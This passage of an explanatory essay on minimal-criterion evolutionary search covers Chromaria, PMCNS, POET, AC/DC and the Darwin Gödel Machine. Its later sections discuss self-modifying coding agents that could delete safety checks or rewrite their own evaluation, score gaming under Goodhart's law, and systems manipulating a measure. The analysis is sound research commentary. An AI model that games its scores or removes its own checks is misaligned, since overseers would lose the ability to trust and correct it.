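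It is harder to establish how long the search could continue, because every experiment stops after a finite number of generations. A search that was still producing larger mazes when it stopped might have levelled off soon afterwards. A longer run makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The mazes' unlimited size shows only that this part of the design sets no ceiling on the search. Computing time also limits the search, because larger mazes take longer to simulate and each evaluation takes more computation as the population of tests grows.

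Researchers also disagree about what to count. Maze size and the number of walls are easy to measure, but a long maze made of one repeated pattern may require no new skill. Routes may differ only because the walls are in different places. *Enhanced POET* (2020) lists measuring unbounded innovation among the problems that still lack a satisfying solution. Greater size alone wouldn't satisfy the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, because larger mazes may still be easy to predict.

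Stanley himself has been cautious. In the discussion that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, one participant worried that such mechanisms might still converge in the long run or stop producing anything new. Stanley replied that diversity for its own sake may not be the goal, and that it stands in for the continued production of interesting solutions, which is harder to define. He also conceded that mazes may become more diverse but will always be mazes. *Talk* says that MCC seems worth running for several years, but that no algorithm is yet worth running forever.

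The experiments so far support calling MCC a divergent search whose problems and solutions can become more complex together, but they don't show that this increase in complexity is inevitable or endless.

### The same test with a different meaning

The rule "solve at least one maze" can become harder to meet during a search, even though the rule itself stays the same, because the available mazes change. At first, an agent might pass by driving straight down a corridor. If the straight corridors later disappear from the queue, an agent that only drives straight will fail, and its successors may have to turn several corners.

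The agents' criterion can also become easier. If mutations remove walls and the simplified mazes spread, an agent that would have failed in an earlier round can pass. The mazes' criterion changes with the agents in the same way. A maze that must be solved by one agent can meet this criterion easily when every agent can turn corners, but may have to be very simple when hardly any can. If only a limited number of agents can pass by solving each maze, the agents' criterion changes even when the mazes stay the same, because it depends on which mazes are already full.

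This is how MCC avoids a problem that can arise in MCNS, where a fixed criterion becomes trivial once almost everything can pass it. It also means that passing doesn't guarantee any lasting ability. An agent from the ten-thousandth round has solved a maze from about that time, but it may never have met a maze from the first round and might fail to solve one. To find out whether the agents have improved, an experimenter would have to keep old mazes and agents, then test later agents on the old mazes and old agents on the later ones.

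The mazes in such a comparison would serve as a fixed test alongside the changing one. A designer could also make a fixed test a second condition for reproduction, so that an agent would have to solve a current maze and pass a test that the mazes could not change. A safety requirement in MCC would probably have to take this form.

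## How strict should the criterion be?

Lehman and Stanley warned in 2010 that a minimal criterion could be too loose or too strict, but they tried only one criterion in each maze, so their results don't show where either problem begins. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) describes Chromaria, an artificial world where the effect of strictness is easier to study because a single number controls how hard the criterion is to meet.

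### How a creature qualifies

Chromaria is a flat white world with colourful borders. Each creature is a small picture made of coloured pixels, and a neural network steers it using the colours underneath and in front of it. The creature travels until its network signals it to plant itself, which it can try only once. If the ground there is close enough to its own colours, the creature becomes a permanent part of the landscape and joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns reproducing much as they do in MCC. If not, the program removes it and it leaves no offspring.

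The program compares a creature with the ground by sorting the pixels of both into eight colours and adding up the differences in each colour's share. Suppose a creature is half magenta and half white, and the ground is a quarter magenta and three quarters white. The shares differ by 0.25 for each colour, or 0.5 in total. Soros and Stanley divide this total by a maximum of 8, one for each colour, so the creature differs from the ground by 6.25 per cent and matches it by 93.75 per cent. They required a match of about 87.5 per cent, so this creature would pass.

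The percentages sound more demanding than they are. Even a creature that has no colour in common with the ground is a 75 per cent match on this scale, because the shares always add up to 1 and the total difference therefore can't exceed 2.

### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

The four conditions that Soros and Stanley built Chromaria to test are:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
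2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley consider a criterion nontrivial if meeting it requires some interaction with the world. In Chromaria, a creature that tries to plant itself where it was born fails, so every lineage has to retain the ability to move. The criterion is meant to stop the population from degenerating into trivial behaviour. Soros and Stanley also warn that an overly demanding criterion would restrict the search, but they don't say how to find a level between trivial and too strict.

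The other conditions concern what a lineage can do once it meets the criterion. Creatures must create new opportunities for others, as trees did for giraffes. In Chromaria, each planted creature adds its colours to the ground, where creatures with similar colours can plant themselves. Creatures must find these places on their own because a designer couldn't direct them to opportunities that don't exist when the search begins. They also need room to become more complex, or the search will eventually run out of new forms.

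The 2014 experiment tested only whether creatures needed to create opportunities for one another. In half of the 20 runs, Soros and Stanley made planted creatures invisible to later ones, so later creatures could match only the original borders and background. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. The creatures' paths varied significantly more in the normal runs, by a factor of about 2.5 in one version of the world and 3.4 in the other. This supports the second condition in Chromaria, but the experiment never varied how strict the criterion was.

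The conditions have influenced later definitions of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* requires that a system's products be learnable, and presents this requirement as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. But Soros wrote in *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) that the field still lacked an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

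### Fifty runs at four levels

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied the strictness of the criterion in Chromaria. They ran Chromaria 50 times from the same seed, for 350,000 reproductions each time. Twenty runs used the original threshold of 87.5 per cent, ten used a stricter 95 per cent, and ten used a looser 75 per cent. In the other ten, the controls, every creature had an offspring, even if it never moved or tried to plant itself.

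They measured diversity by the colours of the creatures' bodies. Each colour was a point in a cube with red, green and blue axes, and dividing each axis into six gave 216 bins. Every 250 reproductions, the researchers placed each parent in the queue into its bin and counted the clusters of neighbouring occupied bins. Three occupied bins in a row and one on the far side of the cube would count as two clusters. They also counted how many bins the population had occupied at any time during the run.

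| Matching threshold | Runs | Average number of bins filled during a run | Average number of separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

The differences in clustering between neighbouring levels were statistically significant in at least 97 per cent of the samples.

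The low cluster count in the strict runs reflects a lack of variety. The count is 1 both when all the parents look alike and when they fill the whole cube, but 100 parents can't fill 216 bins at once, and the strict runs reached only 51 bins in total. Most creatures stayed close to the seed's magenta and blue, and the world barely changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run might compensate for a strict criterion, which would make the failure at 95 per cent partly a matter of speed.

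At 87.5 per cent, the parents formed only slightly more clusters, but the population passed through three and a half times as many bins. It stayed fairly cohesive at any moment while its colours changed a great deal over the run. Soros and colleagues regard this combination of order and change as the desirable middle ground.

The forgiving runs are harder to judge. Soros and colleagues say these runs tended towards chaos, because the parents scattered across many unrelated colours, but they also saw the most diverse behaviour there. The ground had many distinct colours that a creature could navigate by. At the moderate level the colours were harder to tell apart, and many creatures ignored them, moving in a smooth arc and planting themselves once they faced a certain direction. A designer who wanted varied behaviour might therefore prefer the forgiving level of 75 per cent to the moderate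 87.5, which is supposedly better.

If the 2016 experiment used the same scale as the earlier one, a creature would fail the colour test at 75 per cent only if it shared no colour with the ground. To meet the criterion, it would have to do little more than move away from its birthplace and then try to plant itself. Even that modest requirement kept these runs from ending like the control runs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for having some nontrivial criterion than for any particular threshold.

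### Why the control runs stopped changing

The control runs began in chaos, with creatures of many colours planting themselves wherever they tried, but all ten ended in stagnation because the breeding population lost the ability even to request a planting. The control still looks like the most successful version by the colour measures alone, since it filled every bin and had the most clusters.

A creature tries to plant itself only when one output of its neural network is high enough, and mutations sometimes disable that response. In the runs with a criterion, a creature with such a mutation had no offspring, so the mutation disappeared with it. In the control, it reproduced as often as any other creature, so the population gradually lost the ability. The success rate eventually fell to zero, although any attempt to plant would have succeeded, and many creatures crashed into walls. In the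 runs with a criterion, the proportion that planted themselves successfully roughly doubled, whatever the threshold.

The landscape changes only when a creature plants itself, so it then stopped changing. Bodies could still vary in colour, which explains why the colour measures stayed high, but their colours no longer gave other creatures anything new to match.

This result depends partly on how Chromaria works, because its landscape needs planters and the control removed the only reason to plant. It still shows that a population can lose an ability its members don't need in order to reproduce, much as plain novelty search lost viable game maps soon after finding them. The failure may take a different form in other searches. Chromaria doesn't reward novelty, so behaviour decayed without the criterion, whereas novelty search in the open maze kept finding new but useless places to stop.

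The runs also show that the pass rate is a poor guide to how strict the criterion is. Many creatures can meet a very strict criterion if their ancestors did, and they may do so by barely changing. A high pass rate could mean that the criterion is easy or that the population has stopped exploring.

Some systems adjust a criterion automatically. *Genesis*, for example, adjusts the intensity of its constraints to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of its digital organisms viable. That should prevent the organisms from all dying or all surviving, but a population of near-copies could also stay within that range.

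### A threshold that rises with the population

A designer could avoid choosing a fixed level by starting with a criterion that everything meets and raising it as the population improves. Jorge Gomes, Paulo Urbano and Anders Lyhne Christensen developed this into progressive minimal criteria novelty search (PMCNS). *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* describes the criterion as a minimum score on an ordinary fitness function, with selection otherwise working as in MCNS. The threshold normally begins at the lowest possible score, so the search needs no seed.

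The threshold for generation g is:

mc(g) = mc(g − 1) + max(0, S × [v(g) − mc(g − 1)])

Here mc(g − 1) is the previous threshold, and v(g) is the Pth percentile of the current population's fitness scores. With P set at 50, v(g) is the median. S controls how quickly the threshold moves towards v(g), and taking the maximum with zero prevents the threshold from falling.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20, the median score is 0.40 and S is 0.25. The threshold rises by a quarter of the 0.20 gap, to 0.25. An individual that scores 0.22 would have passed in the previous generation but now fails. If the median then drops to 0.22, the threshold stays at 0.25 and more than half the population fails. If the median instead stays at 0.40, the threshold reaches about 0.39 after ten generations.

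Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tested the method on a simulated swarm of five robots that had to share a charging station. Only one could charge at a time, so they had to learn to leave the station as well as find it. The fitness function weighted the number of survivors at 90 per cent and the robots' average energy at 10 per cent. Selection by fitness alone came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. In some of those runs the robots hardly moved, which saved energy but kept them from finding the station.

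Plain novelty search did well when the behaviour description contained only survival and average energy. It did much worse when the researchers added the robots' speed and their distance from the station, because it could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance while most or all of the robots died. PMCNS largely solved this problem. It scored significantly higher than plain novelty search with the longer description and about the same with the shorter one. It found the same broad range of behaviours but spent less time on those in which few robots survived.

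These results favour adding some pressure from fitness, but not necessarily a threshold. A weighted average, with 75 per cent of the weight on novelty and 25 per cent on fitness, also overcame the problem. The rising threshold in PMCNS removed the need to choose a required score, but P, the percentage of the population that should fall short of the threshold, still had to be chosen by experiment. Of the three values tried, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, the final choice was 50.

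### The maze comparison

The method was less successful in a broader test. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared ways of combining novelty with fitness in six mazes, running each method 30 times per maze. Fitness was closeness to the exit, and PMCNS required a robot to score above the median.

PMCNS was "generally ineffective". Its only significant advantage over plain novelty search was that more of the robots it produced could solve the maze. It did better in two of the less deceptive mazes and worse in two highly deceptive ones. The most reliable methods combined novelty and fitness, either by averaging them with equal weight or by treating them as separate objectives and looking for good trade-offs.

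Gomes and colleagues attribute the poor results to deception. When most of the robots have stopped in a dead end, one that backs out falls below the median and scores zero, however novel its behaviour is. The threshold can therefore exclude stepping stones, just as a fitness function does.

The charging task was deceptive too, so deception alone doesn't explain why PMCNS worked there and not in the mazes. It may matter how much a controller's score drops when it leaves a bad strategy. Average energy accounted for only a tenth of the swarm's score, so a controller that stopped saving energy could lose only a little. In a maze, closeness to the exit is the whole score, so turning back can lower it a lot. The threshold may also have moved at different speeds in the two versions, since the description of the 2015 version mentions only the current median and not the gradual rise used in the swarm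 experiment.

### When a rising threshold becomes an objective

The higher P is, the more PMCNS resembles an ordinary search for the highest score. At 0 per cent, everything passes, and the method becomes plain novelty search. At 50 per cent, it selects parents by novelty, but only from the fitter half of the population. At 100 per cent, only the individual with the highest fitness can pass, so novelty has almost no role.

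*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) sets the threshold at a percentile of the current generation's scores, so about the same proportion fails however capable the population becomes. An individual's viability then depends on its rank, and an unchanged individual can become unviable because the others have improved.

The gradual version has much the same effect over a longer period. Its threshold rises with the median and has no upper limit, so an ability that was good enough at generation 50 may not be at generation 200. The score is effectively an objective because the search always favours further progress on it, although less strongly than a search that breeds only the best. The criteria in MCC also change, but no score determines their direction, and they can become easier as well as harder.

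A threshold that rises to a chosen level and then stops would be a compromise. In the charging task, a designer could raise the requirement until four of the five robots had to survive, then leave it there. The search would have an objective while the threshold rose, with the usual risk of deception, but afterwards it would be free to explore every way of keeping four robots alive. The swarm and maze experiments didn't test such a limit. Wang and colleagues' POET also sets an upper limit on scores, but only to reject tasks that are too easy.

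### Setting the level in a new domain

In Chromaria, evolution stagnated when there was no criterion and almost stopped when the criterion was very strict. An intermediate level worked better, but the experiment can't show exactly which level is best, because it tested only three thresholds and started every run from the same seed. A seed with different colours might have been able to change more at the 95 per cent threshold.

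Other domains may be much less sensitive. When Charity and colleagues lowered the pass mark for their simulated houses from 0.2 to 0.1, the search found almost the same number of novel houses, and the difference was tiny compared with the variation between runs. This is probably because a house in which the occupant dies scores zero and fails at either mark. The effect of changing a pass mark depends on how many designs score between the old mark and the new one, so doubling it could exclude few designs, and a small increase could exclude most of the population. Strictness therefore depends less on the pass mark itself than on how many designs score near it, how easily mutation can produce others that pass, and whether the viable designs remain connected.

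A designer seldom knows these things in advance, and none of these experiments provides a rule for predicting them. The practical alternative is to run the search at several levels of strictness and compare the results, which can take a long time. Each run of the 2016 experiment took five to seven days, so all 50 took 250 to 350 days of running time. Shorter trials would save time but could favour the wrong level. Early in the Chromaria experiment, the version with no criterion would have looked the most diverse.

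## Which recent AI systems use minimal criteria?

Since 2019, machine learning researchers have used minimal criteria to screen obstacle courses, language models, test questions and programs that rewrite themselves. They have seldom used these criteria alone. Most of these systems use a pass/fail test to decide what may enter the search, and then a score to decide much of what happens next.

### Obstacle courses within two limits

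Wang and colleagues designed POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, partly to keep challenges that MCC would discard as slightly too hard. It evolves obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. The search starts with flat ground and an untrained agent. In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses at a time and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

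The walker earns points by moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

In POET, a course can have offspring once its agent scores at least 200 on it, which generally means that the agent can reach the end. POET picks parents at random from the eligible courses, so a course where the agent scores 340 is no more likely to be picked than one where the agent scores 205. It then mutates the parents to produce up to 512 new courses. A new course may join the search only if the agent it inherits from its parent scores between 50 and 300 on it.

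The lower limit excludes courses where the agent has too little to build on. When Wang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on hard courses that POET had already solved, the agents learned to stop at a dangerous obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Their best scores on three of these courses were between 13.6 and 39.6, so a score below 50 is roughly what an agent gets when it stops early.

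The upper limit excludes courses that are too easy for agents to learn much more from. One agent learned to shuffle across flat ground without standing up and eventually scored 309. The limit would therefore exclude another flat course as too easy for that agent, even though its gait was poor.

The range between the limits is wide. An agent that scores 60 on a course is far from solving it, and one that scores 280 may have solved it already, but both courses pass. If more courses pass than POET has room to admit, it ranks them. Wang and colleagues write in their general description that POET gives priority to the most novel courses, but in describing their experiments they write that it admits the hardest ones, where the agents score lowest.

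POET uses thresholds only to choose courses, and trains the agents on them by ordinary maximisation. In each round it tries 512 slightly altered copies of each agent on its course, then shifts the agent towards the changes that scored well. It also tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent if another does better. The shuffling agent improved in this way. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and when POET moved that agent back to the flat course, its score eventually reached 349. MCC has no equivalent of this training.

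Wang and colleagues compared POET with training an agent on gradually harder courses, working towards one that POET had solved. With the same amount of computation, this training often worked for the easiest of three classes of course but fell well short in the other two. When agents couldn't transfer between courses, POET solved none in the hardest class. These results support exploring many courses at once and moving agents between them. They don't show how much the two limits on difficulty helped, because none of the comparisons removed those limits.

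POET also set a maximum for each kind of obstacle, which limited how hard its courses could become. In 2020 the same four researchers and three colleagues published Enhanced POET, which aimed for "unbounded invention" of challenges.

### Language models and tasks that evolve together

The recent system most similar to MCC is AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), which Sakana AI researchers present in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. It coevolves a population of language models with a population of tasks for them to solve. The goal is to produce a group of small models with different strengths instead of one large model.

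AC/DC starts with at least three fine-tuned versions of the same base model, such as a general assistant, a coding model and a mathematics model. It makes a new model by blending the changes that fine-tuning made to two parents, and it can then add noise to the result. Merging models takes much less computation than training them. A run of 50 generations took about 324 GPU hours and left about 80 models to choose from.

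In each generation of AC/DC, 16 models produce eight offspring, which attempt about 250 current tasks. Merging sometimes produces a broken model that strings random words together or repeats one sentence endlessly, so AC/DC uses a gibberish filter to discard such models. Another language model reads the new model's responses to three random tasks and judges whether they are coherent. It is instructed that the responses need not be correct, so a model that gets all three tasks wrong in clear sentences will pass. This criterion is easier to meet than MCC's criterion for agents, which requires each agent to solve at least one maze.

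A larger language model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. Each task has a question, an answer and a short program that scores responses. The scientist starts from an existing task and writes a harder, easier or different version, depending on how many of the current models solve the original. A judge rejects the new task if it is too similar to existing ones, and the scientist tries to solve the new task and repairs any faults.

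The impossible-task filter then removes any task that no current model can solve and restores its parent task. This is the same criterion MCC applies to mazes, so it removes tasks that are only slightly too hard along with those whose answers are wrong.

The checks together seem to let few broken tasks through. AC/DC's quality and novelty filters rejected about half of roughly 2,000 tasks. In a blind review of fewer than 50 accepted tasks, human experts judged 97.8 per cent to be clear, consistent and solvable.

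### Ranking the models that pass

AC/DC drops some coherent models. It keeps the model that solves the most tasks and ranks the others by how many tasks they solve that stronger models fail.

Suppose there are ten tasks and room for two models. Model A solves tasks 1 to 6, model B solves tasks 1 to 5, and model C solves only tasks 7 and 8. AC/DC keeps A because it solves the most tasks. B solves nothing that A fails, so its score is 0. C solves two tasks that A and B both fail, out of ten in total, so its score is 20 per cent. AC/DC therefore keeps C and drops B, although B solves more than twice as many tasks. The full version of the score averages the comparisons with up to three stronger models and can give more weight to tasks that few models solve.

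This ranking rewards unusual abilities, much as novelty search does, but only when they produce correct answers. AC/DC then picks parents at random from the models that keep their places. A model therefore has to pass the gibberish filter to enter the ranking, and then keep its place there before it can reproduce.

### How well the evolved models did

After each run, the researchers chose the three or eight models that together solved the most generated tasks. They tested this group on eight public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Their main measure was coverage, the percentage of questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly. The table gives AC/DC's average lead in percentage points across four model families.

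| Compared with | Three evolved models | Eight evolved models |
|---|---|---|
| One small general model, asked as many times | +2.45 | +2.04 |
| Three hand-picked expert models, asked once each | +3.99 | |
| One much larger model, asked once | +2.68 | +10.19 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | −4.52 | +2.99 |

AC/DC's lead of 10.19 points over the larger models overstates its advantage, because AC/DC had eight attempts and they had one. A fairer comparison is with the same small model asked eight times, which reduces the lead to about 2 points. Most of that comes from the DeepSeek family, where AC/DC led by 7.04 points. In the Qwen2 family, it was 1.04 points behind.

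The researchers also collected eight answers from the three expert models, three each from two of them and two from the other. This simple method's coverage was 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than AC/DC's in three of the four families and 6.7 points lower in the DeepSeek family. The researchers object that the split is arbitrary, which is true, but someone who only wanted better coverage could still use the method.

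The averages do not include a fifth family, Llama 3. Eight evolved Llama models covered 61.4 per cent of the questions, while one ordinary Llama model asked eight times covered 65.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower coverage to starting models that merge badly.

Coverage also counts a question as solved if any of the eight answers is right, whereas a user usually needs one answer. When automatic methods were used to choose one answer from each group of eight, AC/DC was on average 0.25 points behind the larger models and 7.17 behind GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026.

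AC/DC can produce useful variety with few resources, but its advantage over simpler ways of getting eight answers is small and depends on the model family.

### Removing a filter

AC/DC is more informative about minimal criteria than POET because the researchers ran it without the gibberish filter. Using Qwen2 models and leaving out one mathematics benchmark, they got these results:

| Version | Coverage with three models | Coverage with eight models |
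|---|---|---|
| Full AC/DC | 60.82% | 69.00% |
| No gibberish filter | 58.43% | 68.12% |
| Ranking by number of tasks solved only | 58.36% | 67.82% |
| No novelty filter for tasks | 60.32% | 68.63% |
| None of the tested components | 58.46% | 61.98% |

Removing the gibberish filter lowered performance by 2.39 points with three models but only 0.88 with eight. The filter may matter because the ranking gives more credit for solving tasks that stronger models fail. Although a broken model should solve few tasks, it could match one of those answers by luck and get more credit than a competent model that solves only common tasks. The researchers had a similar worry about accidental matches when they designed the filter.

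The researchers didn't report a test without the impossible-task filter. In the nearest comparison, eight Qwen2.5 models reached 67.93 per cent coverage when the tasks evolved and 64.31 per cent when they stayed fixed. But the researchers used models from generation 5 to represent the fixed tasks, assuming that progress would have stopped there. The models in the full version had 45 more generations to improve, so the difference may not come from the evolving tasks, let alone from the filter.

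During evolution, AC/DC also cut off every answer at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long-winded model was likely to fail tasks it could otherwise solve. When the researchers later imposed short limits on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, the average lead of eight evolved models over the larger models grew by 5.70 points, while their lead over one small model asked eight times grew by only 1.07. The researchers suggest that adding criteria could be easier than writing a training objective for a desired behaviour. The result gives this some support, but it doesn't test a pass/fail criterion for brevity, because the limit worked by lowering a model's task score.

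### Keeping problems of middling difficulty

AC/DC's last filter removes tasks that are impossible for the current models but not trivial ones, whereas POET's limits exclude both. A two-sided filter also suits self-play, where a language model trains on problems written by itself or by a copy. The model can attempt each problem several times, and the filter can keep only the problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

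If training works by comparing attempts at the same problem and favouring the successful ones, the other problems teach nothing. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts and has a probability p of succeeding each time. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99 per cent when p is 0.5, but only about 8 per cent when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A filter for middling difficulty therefore saves computation. The problems that pass the filter change as the model learns, because a problem that was too hard may become suitable and later too easy.

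The filter cannot detect why the model sometimes fails. If the model guesses on a yes-or-no question with a meaningless answer key, it will succeed about 50 per cent of the time. That looks like ideal difficulty, so the question passes the filter even though it teaches nothing. The system needs a separate check that the answers are correct, as AC/DC has for its tasks.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

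In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an archive of coding agents that evolve by producing offspring, each made when an agent edits a copy of its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding problems instead.

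Each agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its instructions, tools and working methods. Only the program evolves. In each round, a second language model examines a parent agent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent makes the change to its own code. One such change let an agent replace a few lines of a file, whereas earlier versions had to rewrite the whole file.

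To enter the archive, a new agent must compile and still be able to edit a codebase. Zhang and colleagues check this with ten coding tasks before they use computation on a longer evaluation. In a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3 per cent) could still edit code, and the search discarded the rest.

This criterion is unusually close to the biological model because an agent here reproduces by editing code. An agent that can no longer edit code could not have offspring even if it stayed in the archive. The test does not require improvement, so an agent that solves fewer problems than its parent can still pass.

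### Choosing parents from the archive

Once agents are in the archive, their scores matter a great deal. If an agent solves a fraction α of the benchmark tasks and already has n children that can edit code, its weight in the choice of parents is:

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first part of an agent's weight rises with its performance, most steeply around 50 per cent. The second part falls as the agent has more children, which gives agents with few children a better chance of being chosen. The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

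Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 38% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 45% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 18% |

All three agents meet the same criterion, but their chances of becoming a parent differ widely. A solves many more tasks than B, but B is slightly more likely to be chosen because A already has four working children. If none of the agents had children, A's weight would be 0.5, and the search would be more than ten times as likely to choose A as C.

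After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in the evaluation, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are low by current standards, but comparisons between versions of the search are still useful.

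When Zhang and colleagues always chose the best agent as the parent, the final score on SWE-bench was 39.7 per cent instead of 50, and the score on a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks was 30 per cent instead of 38. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 8-point gap is probably not due to chance. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that did worse than their own parents, and a search that always chose the best agent would probably not have built on them.

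This is evidence for keeping weaker agents eligible. It is not a test of the entry criterion, which stayed in place in every version.

### What became of the entry test

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding is also likely to get better at rewriting itself, which may not be true of an agent that gets better at reviewing research papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the program that proposes changes editable too. Their agents improved at paper review and at designing rewards for robots, and did about as well at coding as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

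*Hyperagents* describes a search that evaluates each new agent and then adds it to the archive, but does not mention a pass/fail test for entry. Whether children compile still affects the choice of parents. High performance raises an agent's chance of selection, and each of its children that compiles lowers it. A minimal criterion is therefore much less prominent in this search than in the 2025 system.

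Other successors have also focused on how to choose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a score rather than a minimal criterion. The score is calculated for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, so it could favour an agent that performs poorly itself but has promising offspring.

The 2025 system and the main *Hyperagents* experiments did not let agents change how the search selects parents. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary experiments with a selection method that can improve itself, and say that a fully self-referential system should in principle also be able to modify its evaluation. A minimal criterion would constrain such a system less, because the agents it was meant to exclude could help rewrite it.

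### Competence, safety and the score that remains

| System | What must pass | Requirement | Who or what tests it | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | An obstacle course | Its agent scores between 50 and 300 | A fixed scoring formula | If places are short, POET ranks the courses; it trains each agent to raise its score |
| AC/DC | A language model | Its answers to three tasks are coherent | Another language model | AC/DC ranks it by the tasks it solves that stronger models fail |
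| AC/DC | A task | At least one current model solves it | The current models and a scoring program | AC/DC uses it to score the models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | It compiles and can still edit code | A trial on ten coding tasks | A high score and few working children make it likelier to become a parent |

All four criteria check for competence or the usefulness of a task, and none checks for safety. A language model that gives harmful advice in clear sentences passes AC/DC's gibberish filter. A coding agent that has deleted a safety check from its own program passes the Darwin Gödel Machine's test if it can still edit code.

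Zhang and colleagues used safeguards separate from the minimal criterion. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored the changes, and recorded every agent's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour but warn that misalignment could grow over successive generations if the benchmark omits safety. One option they raise is a part of the system that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

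A designer could add a safety criterion where these systems already discard failures. This would exclude any agent that failed the safety test but would not change how the search chose among the rest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, if two equally safe agents had no children, one that solved half the coding tasks would still be ten times as likely to reproduce as one that solved a fifth of them. The search would still favour any change that raised the coding score, including unsafe changes the test missed.

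## Is a pass mark harder to game than a score?

A search that breeds from the highest scorers will favour anything that raises the score, including changes unrelated to what the designer wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could travel over land, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collect 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think this kind of mismatch between the score and the designer's aim is probably the most common surprise.

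The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen. The measure may be only loosely related to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Hard selection may reach extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds, which is roughly what happened to Sims. The measure and the goal may have a common cause, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Finally, the system under selection may actively manipulate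 the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its language models as too weak to do this, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems will be able to.

### What a threshold removes

With a minimal criterion, an individual gains nothing directly by exploiting the measure beyond the pass mark. If Sims had allowed every creature above a modest speed to reproduce, the fastest faller would have had no reproductive advantage over a slow crawler that also passed. Falling would still have been a way to pass, but it would not have displaced the crawlers.

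*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example that makes the difference easy to see. A language model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest score, because the score partly measures something irrelevant. A system that maximises the score always gives C. Now suppose the pass mark is 0.6, and the system chooses among passing answers in proportion to how often the unfiltered model gives them. A and C pass, and the system gives C about 4 per cent of the time. Average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the unfiltered model and 0.4 for the maximiser.

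But if the pass mark is 0.63, only C passes, and the result is exactly as bad as with maximisation. A pass mark helps when it is low enough to admit good answers along with the bad one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimisation as a rising threshold. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and calculate the average of G among candidates whose measure exceeds m. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the average goal keeps rising as m rises. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the highest measurements can come mostly from those errors. In the case they work through, the average goal then sinks towards zero, its lowest possible value.

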